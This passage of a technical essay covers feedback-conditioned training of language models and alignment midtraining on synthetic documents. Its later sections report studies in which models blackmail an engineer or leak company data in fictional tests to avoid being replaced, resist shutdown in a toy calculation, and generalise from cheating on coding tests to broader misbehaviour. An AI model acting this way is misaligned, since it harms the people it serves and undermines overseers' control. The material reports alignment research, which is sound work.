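| Answer | Original probability | Chance of praise | Product | Probability when asked for praise |
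|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.36, which is the model's chance of praise before anyone asks for it. Asking raises it to 0.50.

A model can learn this distribution with the next-token loss alone by training on answers labelled with the feedback they received. Among the answers labelled "good", the three answers occur in the proportions of the last column. FUDGE applies the same rule one token at a time with a separate classifier, whereas here the model learns the distribution directly. The judge only has to label the answers, so nobody has to calculate p(good | x, y).

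A developer could also discard the unpraised answers and run SFT on the rest. This has the same target, because if the label has only two values, the discarded answers do not change what an ideal model would do when asked for "good". *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) therefore treats rejection sampling and Decision Transformers as one technique, "success conditioning".

### Which reward does this maximise?

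The best policy under RLHF's KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Set β to 1 and let the reward be the logarithm of the chance of praise:

r(x, y) = log p(good | x, y)

Then exp(r) is p(good | x, y), and the formula for the best policy becomes Bayes' rule. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this for written feedback. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), makes the general connection, describing the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating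 Bayesian calculations.

The example confirms this. The objective is the average log probability of praise minus the KL divergence from the original model. The original policy scores −1.18, and the policy in the last column scores −1.02. A policy that always gives answer C, the judge's favourite, scores −2.41, because the KL penalty for never giving A or B outweighs the extra praise.

Asking for praise maximises a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of praise. Because logarithms depend on ratios, an answer with a 90% chance of praise scores only slightly better than one with an 80% chance, and a 99% answer scores almost the same as a 98% one. Once a judge praises nearly everything, asking for praise has almost no effect. A reward model trained on comparisons can still separate two answers that are both very likely to be praised, since its scores have no upper limit. Asking for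 praise also gives the developer no β to adjust.

Both kinds of training have the same target distribution, but they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy ‖ target), which requires the log probability of praise for each answer. Luo and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this for a human judge. The next-token loss minimises KL(target ‖ policy), which needs only labelled examples. An ideal model reaches the same distribution either way, but a model that cannot match the target exactly will tend to cover all the praised answers under the next-token loss and is more likely to concentrate on some of them under reinforcement learning.

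A logarithm also appears in how training weights different questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximises the average success rate, P. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that training on correct answers found by rejection sampling comes close to maximising the average of log P instead. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this logarithm as its explicit objective, by analogy with cross-entropy. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so a question the model solves 5% of the time gets 20 times its ordinary weight, and one it solves 90% of the time gets 1.1 times. The extra weight has no effect on a question where every attempt fails.

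### Why repeated rounds matter

After one round, we can prompt the model for new answers that would earn praise, label them and train it again. The second round starts from probabilities of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25 and multiplies them by the same chances of praise as before.

| Rounds | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Overall chance of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
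| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

After n rounds, each original probability is weighted by p(good | x, y)^n. This is the solution of the RLHF problem with β = 1/n, so the number of rounds sets the strength of the penalty. More passes over the original answers would not have this effect, because they only bring the model closer to the one-round result.

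The table also shows that by the tenth round the model gives answer C almost every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse, and show that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also causes it. They argue that it would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to produce varied text.

Russo gives a formula for the gain from one round. If the whole answer counts as a single choice, the relative gain in the chance of success equals the variance of that chance across the model's answers, divided by the square of its mean. In the example this is 0.0504 / 0.1296, or 39%, a rise from 0.36 to 0.50. A variance cannot be negative, so exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. But the gain can be tiny. If a model picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises its success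 rate from 50% to 50.005%. That is 1% of what it could gain by always choosing the better option.

The same 39% also equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one, another measure of the distance between two distributions. A developer can estimate this divergence without collecting new feedback, using the two models' probabilities on successful answers that already have labels. A model that has hardly changed by this measure has hardly improved. For choices made token by token, the equality holds for a first-order estimate of the gain.

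An older paper, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict the guarantee. It found that relabelling attempts with their outcomes and imitating them does not necessarily improve a policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The results probably differ in large part because Russo compares the new policy with whatever produced the data. If a developer pools answers that the model wrote for several different requests, the new model can do better than the pool and still do worse on one request than the old model did.

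All of this describes an ideal learner. With a perfect answer checker, the chance of praise is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so a single round should eliminate every wrong answer and later rounds should change nothing. Real models do not behave like that, because they often cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new questions. Repeated rounds then also help by providing new examples, including answers that the judge criticised even though the model wrote them when asked for an answer that would earn praise.

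### Good answers that the model almost never writes

Conditioning on good feedback can only reweight answers the model already produces. One round can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1 / P(good | x), which is 2.8 in the example. If the model writes a perfect answer once in a million attempts, one round raises that to at most 2.8 in a million. In practice, the perfect answer would probably never appear in the training data.

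Russo attributes this caution to the method's implicit limit on the χ² divergence. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 contributes 9.8 to the χ² divergence but only 0.46 to the KL divergence, while dropping an answer with a probability of 0.1 contributes only 0.1 to χ². The method therefore removes common mistakes quickly but is very slow to make rare successes more likely. Online reinforcement learning has part of this problem too.

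### Asking for a higher score than the data contain

A developer who puts a numerical score in the prompt can ask for a score that no training example achieved. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. In the previous section, reward prompts with scores outside the usual range gave both good and nonsensical results.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions under which this kind of request leads to a near-optimal policy. The same action must nearly always have the same result, the developer must know which score to ask for, and the data must contain enough attempts that achieved that score. The paper's upper bound on the error grows in inverse proportion to the share of such attempts.

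That share can be tiny. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two paths and then makes a long series of further choices. The better path offers more reward per step, but the people or programs that produced the data rarely made the right moves on it. A total score of 3 therefore comes from the worse path about 16 times as often as from the better one, so asking for 3 leads the model to the worse path. Only very high scores indicate the better path, and with 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in ten billion achieves one.

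A method that estimates the value of each step, as a critic does, avoids this problem because it can combine what it learned from different attempts, even if none of them fully succeeded. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where a ball had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring in which it lost points. Random attempts that reached the goal usually lost more points in the ring than they gained. The score-conditioned methods never learned to finish with a positive score, but they did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal.

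### Mistaking luck for a good choice

Some attempts succeed by luck, so copying successful attempts can give a poor average reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other never gives exactly 1. The data contain each action equally often, so among the attempts that received 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the first gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions, which leave out the first gamble's losses, and averages −0.17 however much data it has.

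Repeated rounds would help here. The gamble gives a reward of 1 only half as often as the safe action, so its share would fall from a third to a fifth and then a ninth. But more rounds cannot help if the safe action never gives the requested reward. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues (with numbers added), a safe action always gives 0.9, and a risky one gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for exactly 1 always takes the risk and averages 0.1. Russo describes the same trade-off in general terms. A stricter definition of success can increase each round's gain, but the gain is in meeting that definition, which may no longer match the true aim.

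Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups attempts by features that don't depend on luck and conditions on each group's average reward. It scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for plain conditioning, and raised the score on the number puzzle 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81. However, to remove the effect of luck, ESPER trains four models besides the policy, including one that predicts how the environment will respond, while plain conditioning needs no such auxiliary networks.

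This kind of luck matters much less when a model gives a single answer to a single prompt. Picking a token only appends it to the text, so Russo uses text generation as an example of a process whose transitions involve no chance. A noisy judge doesn't cause the same error either, because Bayes' rule already uses the probability of praise. The noise does bring the answers' probabilities of praise closer together, which slows improvement. Luck matters more again when the model talks to a person or uses tools, because it doesn't control the replies.

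### A policy conditioned on written comments

Luo and colleagues tested the idea with written comments instead of labels or scores. They argue that a single number discards too much, since a judge might give 0.8 both to a correct but redundant answer and to a compact one full of typos. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to produce an answer that would receive a given comment.

They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Training has two stages:

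1. Offline, the model writes eight answers to each question, and GPT-5-nano comments on some of them. The model then trains on texts that start with the comment, between two special markers, followed by the question and the answer. The loss is the next-token loss on the answer.
2. Online, the prompt starts with a positive comment such as "Accurate and clear". The model writes four answers to each question, GPT-5-nano comments on every one, and the model trains on the answers together with the comments they actually received.

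If an answer conditioned on the feedback "Accurate and clear" contains a mistake, it goes into the training data with the criticism it received. This is hindsight relabelling again, but with a much more specific label than "wrong answer".

The table gives average scores. For the general reasoning tests, Luo and colleagues trained on a separate set of questions from several subjects. GRPO used numerical scores from the same judge, so this comparison is fairer than most of the earlier ones.

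| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In mathematics, the offline stage added less than two points, and the online rounds added another ten. This fits the calculation above, in which a single round of conditioning leaves much of the possible gain unrealised. However, the online stage also gave the model a lot of additional training, which could explain the larger gain.

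The result against GRPO is a tie. Two of the five mathematics tests are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either would raise the average by 0.67 points, twice the gap between the methods. Only one of the seven configurations of the online stage that Luo and colleagues report matched GRPO. It made four updates to the model for every batch of answers instead of one. The other six scored between 32.8% and 37.7%.

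The model improved even when the judge's comments were casual, such as a user's remark that the answer looks right. Its score rose by 5.8 points, 2.5 points less than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

### What happens when the comment changes

To test whether the model had learned to use the comments, Luo and colleagues varied them on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The original model solved 63.8%. After offline training, it solved 68.5% when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% when it contained a fully negative one. Training on bad answers had taught the model to write them on request without making its good answers worse. But rejection sampling, which never used the bad answers, reached 69.2%, so training on them doesn't seem to have improved the good answers either.

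The model also responded to parts of a comment unrelated to quality. When the prompt described an answer as correct but with superfluous code, 74% of the answers contained code and accuracy dropped to 53.9%, well below the original model's.

In the online stage, many positive comments praised answers for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers when asked for them, the judge approved of their brevity, and training on them made the next answers shorter still. The loss became unstable and the length kept shrinking. Repeated rounds should have this effect, because each round multiplies every answer's probability by its chance of earning that praise, and nothing in the method keeps the policy near its starting point. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the prompts, the answers grew steadily longer, as they do with GRPO.

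### Did the method need a verifier?

Luo and colleagues say that their method works without verifiers, conversion to numbers or data filtering, but that is true only of the loss. In the offline stage, they discarded every question on which the eight answers were all correct or all wrong. From each remaining question they chose one correct and one wrong answer for GPT-5-nano to comment on, so they had to know which answers were correct. They also used numerical scores from the judge to decide which comments were positive enough for the online prompts.

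The selection can make a large difference. Suppose the model solves a question 10% of the time, and the judge praises 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then only 31% of the praised answers are correct. If the data are first balanced to contain one correct answer for every wrong one, that share rises to 80%, so much of the accuracy comes from the selection rather than the judge. The online stage, which produced most of the improvement in mathematics, used no such selection. The results are therefore stronger evidence that conditioning on a judge's comments can keep improving a model than that it can start without a verifier.

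The Bayes argument is also less secure for free-form comments than for labels. A label such as "good" occurs thousands of times in the data, but a particular sentence of praise may occur only once. If each wording counts as a separate result, the data don't meet Brandfonbrener and colleagues' requirement of enough examples of the requested result. The method has to rely on the model having learned in pretraining that "clear and correct" and "accurate and easy to follow" mean nearly the same thing. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that the field still lacks formal guarantees about when written feedback improves a policy or reduces the data it needs. They also warn that models trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

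### Using the comment to correct the answer

A comment often explains how to fix an answer, but conditioning on the comment makes poor use of that explanation. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the example of a program that fails with a division by zero on line 73. A feedback-conditional policy trained on this failure learns to respond to a request for that error message by writing a program that divides by zero. Their method instead shows the model the error and uses its revised predictions to identify which tokens in the original program were mistakes. The model then learns to avoid those mistakes without seeing the error, a form of self-distillation.

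With Qwen3-8B, this method solved 48.8% of problems on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The method depends on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, a mixture of the method and GRPO did significantly better than the method alone.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses comments as an intermediate step. Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, receives a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and tries again. One version trains the model to give the improved answer at the first attempt, and another trains it to predict the critique alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the original model solved 5.8%, GRPO raised this to 37.3%, and the two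 versions reached 80.2% and 88.0%. The gains over GRPO were much smaller in mathematics, where the two versions scored 54.8% and 56.7% on MATH500 and GRPO scored 52.6%.

The puzzle results suggest that critiques can help when good answers are rare, because a critique can lead the model to a solution it would hardly ever write unprompted. The content of the critique also matters, since the first version did worse when Song, Chen and colleagues replaced the critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Both papers measure their gains against GRPO rather than a feedback-conditional policy, and both train with a form of reinforcement learning, so they are evidence for written feedback more than for the next-token objective.

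## Can documents about good behaviour align a model?

In every method described so far, a judge evaluates particular answers or passages, and the model trains on those judgements. Developers can also write documents that describe how an AI behaves and why, and train the model on those. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text (news reports, lecture transcripts, short stories, office memos). They have no scores attached, and the model trains on them with the usual next-token loss.

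Somebody still has to decide what good behaviour is, and the documents express that decision. The method needs millions of tokens of text, so in practice a language model writes the documents from a specification. Developers add the documents throughout pretraining or during midtraining, a stage of continued pretraining on selected text before any chat training.

### How a description could change behaviour

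SFT trains a model on examples of an assistant answering users. A document about an assistant usually contains no such examples, so it can affect the model's behaviour only if the model generalises from it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement during training and applies it in a different setting.

The sum used earlier for control tokens can illustrate this, with kinds of AI in place of kinds of text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of the AIs described in the model's training data are schemers, who resist being shut down 90% of the time, and the rest resist 10% of the time. The model then predicts resistance with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If new documents cut the expected share of schemers to 5%, the probability falls to 0.14, even if none of those documents mentions a shutdown.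 The documents change what the model predicts when no control token specifies which kind of text to write.

Tice and colleagues suspect that ordinary web text makes models less aligned. It contains a lot of science fiction and safety research about AIs that deceive people, and a model prompted to act as an AI may behave as those texts describe.

### Stories about AIs in the pretraining data

To test this, Tice and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, such as building a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own goals. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote thousands of documents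 in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and thousands more in which it makes the bad one. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
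| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the main result. An average of about 2,800 documents matched each article question, so the fall from 45% to 9% could partly be memorisation. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions can't come from memorising particular answers. But the model could have learned a general rule for picking the more cautious of two options, which would look the same on a two-choice test as a change in conduct. The evidence that stories of AI misbehaviour make models misbehave is mixed. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding more of these stories made little difference on one set of questions and none on the other.

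Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT, followed by DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still made the bad choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. This gain is over post-training that had other aims, since its safety data mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test was about AIs that deceive or seek power. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one.

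The documents worked almost as well when they were added late in training. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time. A model that saw them only in an extra final stage, the last 1% of its training, did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. In tests before post-training, adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, also gave most of the benefit. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model without paying for a new pretraining run.

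Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout training and to 47% with documents added late. The drop was larger on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55% with documents throughout. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this may be noise.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a stronger model, one the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model. The model trained on 340 million tokens of these documents, then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. On the original test questions, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. On chat tests, the model trained on bad examples did about as well as the one trained on good examples, and both matched or beat a model trained on neither.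 On tests of agents, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

If stories about misbehaving AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the model can't simply be imitating the AIs it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, so later training can address them more efficiently. The experiment left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas the studies with the largest effects combined documents with examples of good behaviour.

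### Model spec midtraining: giving the reasons first

Examples of good behaviour rarely show why the behaviour is good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model fine-tuned on chats in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might learn to like cheap things, American things or only cream cheese, since the chats are consistent with all three.

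One method is to train the base model on documents about its specification, including the reasons for it, before fine-tuning. In a test of this method, two specifications explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned on identical examples about cheese. Because the explanations differed, the same fine-tuning led the first copy to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second to take more pro-American positions on politics.

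Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment approximately with six models. Documents praising American culture can make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese, so the researchers measured what the combination added:

(documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

If each treatment raised a score by 10 points on its own and the two together raised it by 20, this measure would be zero. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese chats. Of the 12 results from two specifications and six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. The effect seems to be real but unreliable, at least at this scale.

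The main safety experiment of Li and colleagues used two 32-billion-parameter models. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The specification explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The documents totalled 41 million tokens. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools or email, so nothing in them resembled the test.

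| Added training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same SFT | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone did much worse than combining them with SFT examples. SFT alone needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to match the combined method, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. With enough examples that included reasoning, though, SFT alone on Qwen3 performed as well as the combined method.

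The gain from the documents is much more certain for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 48% of the time with SFT alone and 3% of the time with both SFT and documents. For Qwen3 the figures were 14% and 11%, so most of its improvement came from the SFT examples.

Li and colleagues also asked whether a specification should explain its rules. They started with five rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length, one adding reasons and the other adding detailed sub-rules. Both led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Adding reasons did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules.

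### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Anthropic has used similar documents to train its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when it acted as an agent, it behaved like an AI in the dramatic stories it had learned from in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

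To change that expectation, the researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, along with stories about AIs that live up to it. Many of the stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, with narration of its thoughts, and some showed it setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. Although the stories were not about blackmail, training a base model on a large set of these documents and stories, followed by a small amount of chat training, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

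Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format mattered. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Documents may work better because the model has always acquired facts from them. A model trained on a chat containing an unfamiliar fact might learn the fact, but it might also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic.

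The gain from training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the documents, and ran reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Those three started ahead of the fourth and stayed ahead. The test conditions were favourable, since the rewards and the documents encouraged similar behaviour.

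A separate SFT experiment compared two ways of choosing training examples. The researchers generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has an unethical way to reach its goal, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on its own responses. Training on about 10,000 responses in which a language-model judge found that the AI had resisted the temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses by their score from the preference model (the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF) worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave. The result is little evidence about reward models in general, but it shows that one can score responses poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

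Improving the responses lowered the rate far more than the choice of filter did. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers had the model write its responses under instructions to consider its ethical obligations, then removed those instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the better set it also explained why.

Chats in which Claude advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma were even more effective per token. Three million tokens of them matched 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, at a rate of about 1%. Almost all of that benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and without this step the rate was 19%. These chats are SFT data, not documents, but they support the same conclusion as the experiments with explained rules, that a model generalises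 better from behaviour that comes with reasons.

### What 164 conflicting examples can do

Real training data contain mistakes, so Baines and colleagues studied how well a model retains the lessons of documents when some later examples contradict them. They invented a world for the study so that they could control everything in it.

In this world, AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. A clerk may follow the Charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly based on skill, rest and past assignments, or pick the cheapest crew. One model, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, while a control model trained on unrelated text. Both then went through general chat training and fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest in every example. In two other versions, the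 researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter in new cases where the two choices differed.

| Fine-tuning examples | Model with Charter documents | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both rules | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% |
| 2% favour the Charter | 92% | 77% |

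The documents add 53 points in the first row and 8 in the second. The control model in the third row followed the Charter 77% of the time, so 164 decisive examples had three-quarters of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. Adding more documents hardly helped. Even with a billion tokens, the 2% of conflicting examples reduced how often the model followed the Charter from 89% to 17%. The effect of documents about profit was somewhat harder to override. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

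A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that, after training on the documents, the model treats the Charter as a million times more likely than profit to be the rule behind the examples. The 8,028 examples that fit both rules are equally probable under either, so they leave the odds unchanged. If each of the 164 conflicting examples is twice as probable under profit, the first 20 make the odds roughly even and the rest shift them towards profit.

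In that sense the model was right to switch, because picking the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples and the Charter fits only 98% of them. A developer would have wanted it to treat the other 2% as errors, but nothing in the data marked them as such. Baines and colleagues avoided this objection in another test, where 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit, and the rest fitted both. With the examples evenly balanced, the documents should have determined which one the model followed, yet most of their effect disappeared.

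Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. The model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time had equal knowledge of the rules and described themselves as putting rules before profit about equally often.

The conflict is also milder in a more realistic setting. Baines and colleagues reran the email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5 and replaced 2% of the good examples with bad ones. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model midtrained on documents, and from 44% to 65% in the model without midtraining. The midtrained model was still much safer, though the bad examples raised both rates by similar amounts. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model returned to the rate it had before any of this training.

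### Rules that nobody demonstrates

The strongest argument for documents is that developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation. Baines and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on examples of only five of the Charter's seven rules, while the documents covered all seven. This time every example followed the Charter. The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without documents. On the other two, documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

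About half of the documents contained worked examples, so even these gains did not come from description alone. In a test with a 12-billion-parameter model, documents raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with an equal amount of general discussion, Charter-following rose only to 37%.

A second invented setting gave a worse result. The documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and the fine-tuning examples used four of its unusual rules. Fine-tuning made the models better at those four rules but worse at four others that they had only read about, partly erasing what they had learned from the documents.

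Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues found that the documents produced a 34% gain in Charter-following after SFT and an 8% gain after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, on a task where both rules earned the same reward. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the Charter's ideas to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

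### Starting from the first token

If later training can so easily override documents, one response is to start earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put an assistant's voice into the pretraining text itself. They took about 10% of the documents, half of that text harmful and half harmless, and inserted a short comment at a random point in each. The comment begins with a marker for the assistant, reacts to the text in the first person, and cites articles of a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training data. (Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, insert safety labels after every few sentences instead, which is closer to the labelled pretraining described earlier.)

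The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the comments from the first token, and another's included them only in midtraining. All the models then went through the same SFT. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, the model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one given them only in midtraining. The latter did no better than a model trained without comments. Adding the comments in midtraining was enough to help the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

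This seems to contradict the finding of Tice and colleagues that documents introduced late work almost as well as early ones. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Tice and colleagues used questions in the same style as the situations in their documents, while the dilemmas here were less similar to the documents. Scale may matter too. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, starting early improved results on the dilemmas by only about 4 points. Two sizes with one run each are too few to establish a trend, but small experiments could underestimate the benefit of starting early.

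The benefit depended on writing the SFT answers in the same voice as the comments, a condition that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they used the datasets' original answers instead, much of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. With a matching voice, the assistant could draw on things it had learned only in pretraining. When the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as it did with those examples included. A model trained without the comments never cited it.

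Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples made all the models less aligned, even those that had learned values from the first token of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that models with an early start still did better on values than the others. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

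### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement disappears if documents mainly set the model's expectations for cases that later training leaves open. In the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with several values, and the documents determined which of them the model adopted. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded much the same behaviour as their documents described. In the shipping experiment, the 164 examples contradicted the documents on the same question, and the model followed the examples.

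Later training can also weaken the effect, even when it doesn't contradict the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,700 documents linking good AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on chats with similar content. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied 27 times as many tokens as the chats. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The chemistry experiment suggests that keeping some of the relevant data in every later stage would be a simple remedy.

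The effect of such documents also depends on what the model already believes. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests often starts misbehaving in unrelated ways, seemingly because it learned in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break this link by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view in debate. But when reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had not read the documents. When documents instead linked cheating to particular ethical views, which was a new association, the model adopted those views once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association much more predictably than they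 can override one.

That doesn't explain the shipping results, since the Charter was fictional and the models had no earlier beliefs about it. The documents formed a new association there, and 164 examples still overrode it. Both experiments show that a model's statements about its values don't reliably predict how it will act after more training. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better knowledge of the constitution also blackmailed less, but they compared different sets of documents followed by similar chat training. Baines and colleagues kept the documents fixed and changed the fine-tuning, and knowledge no longer predicted behaviour.

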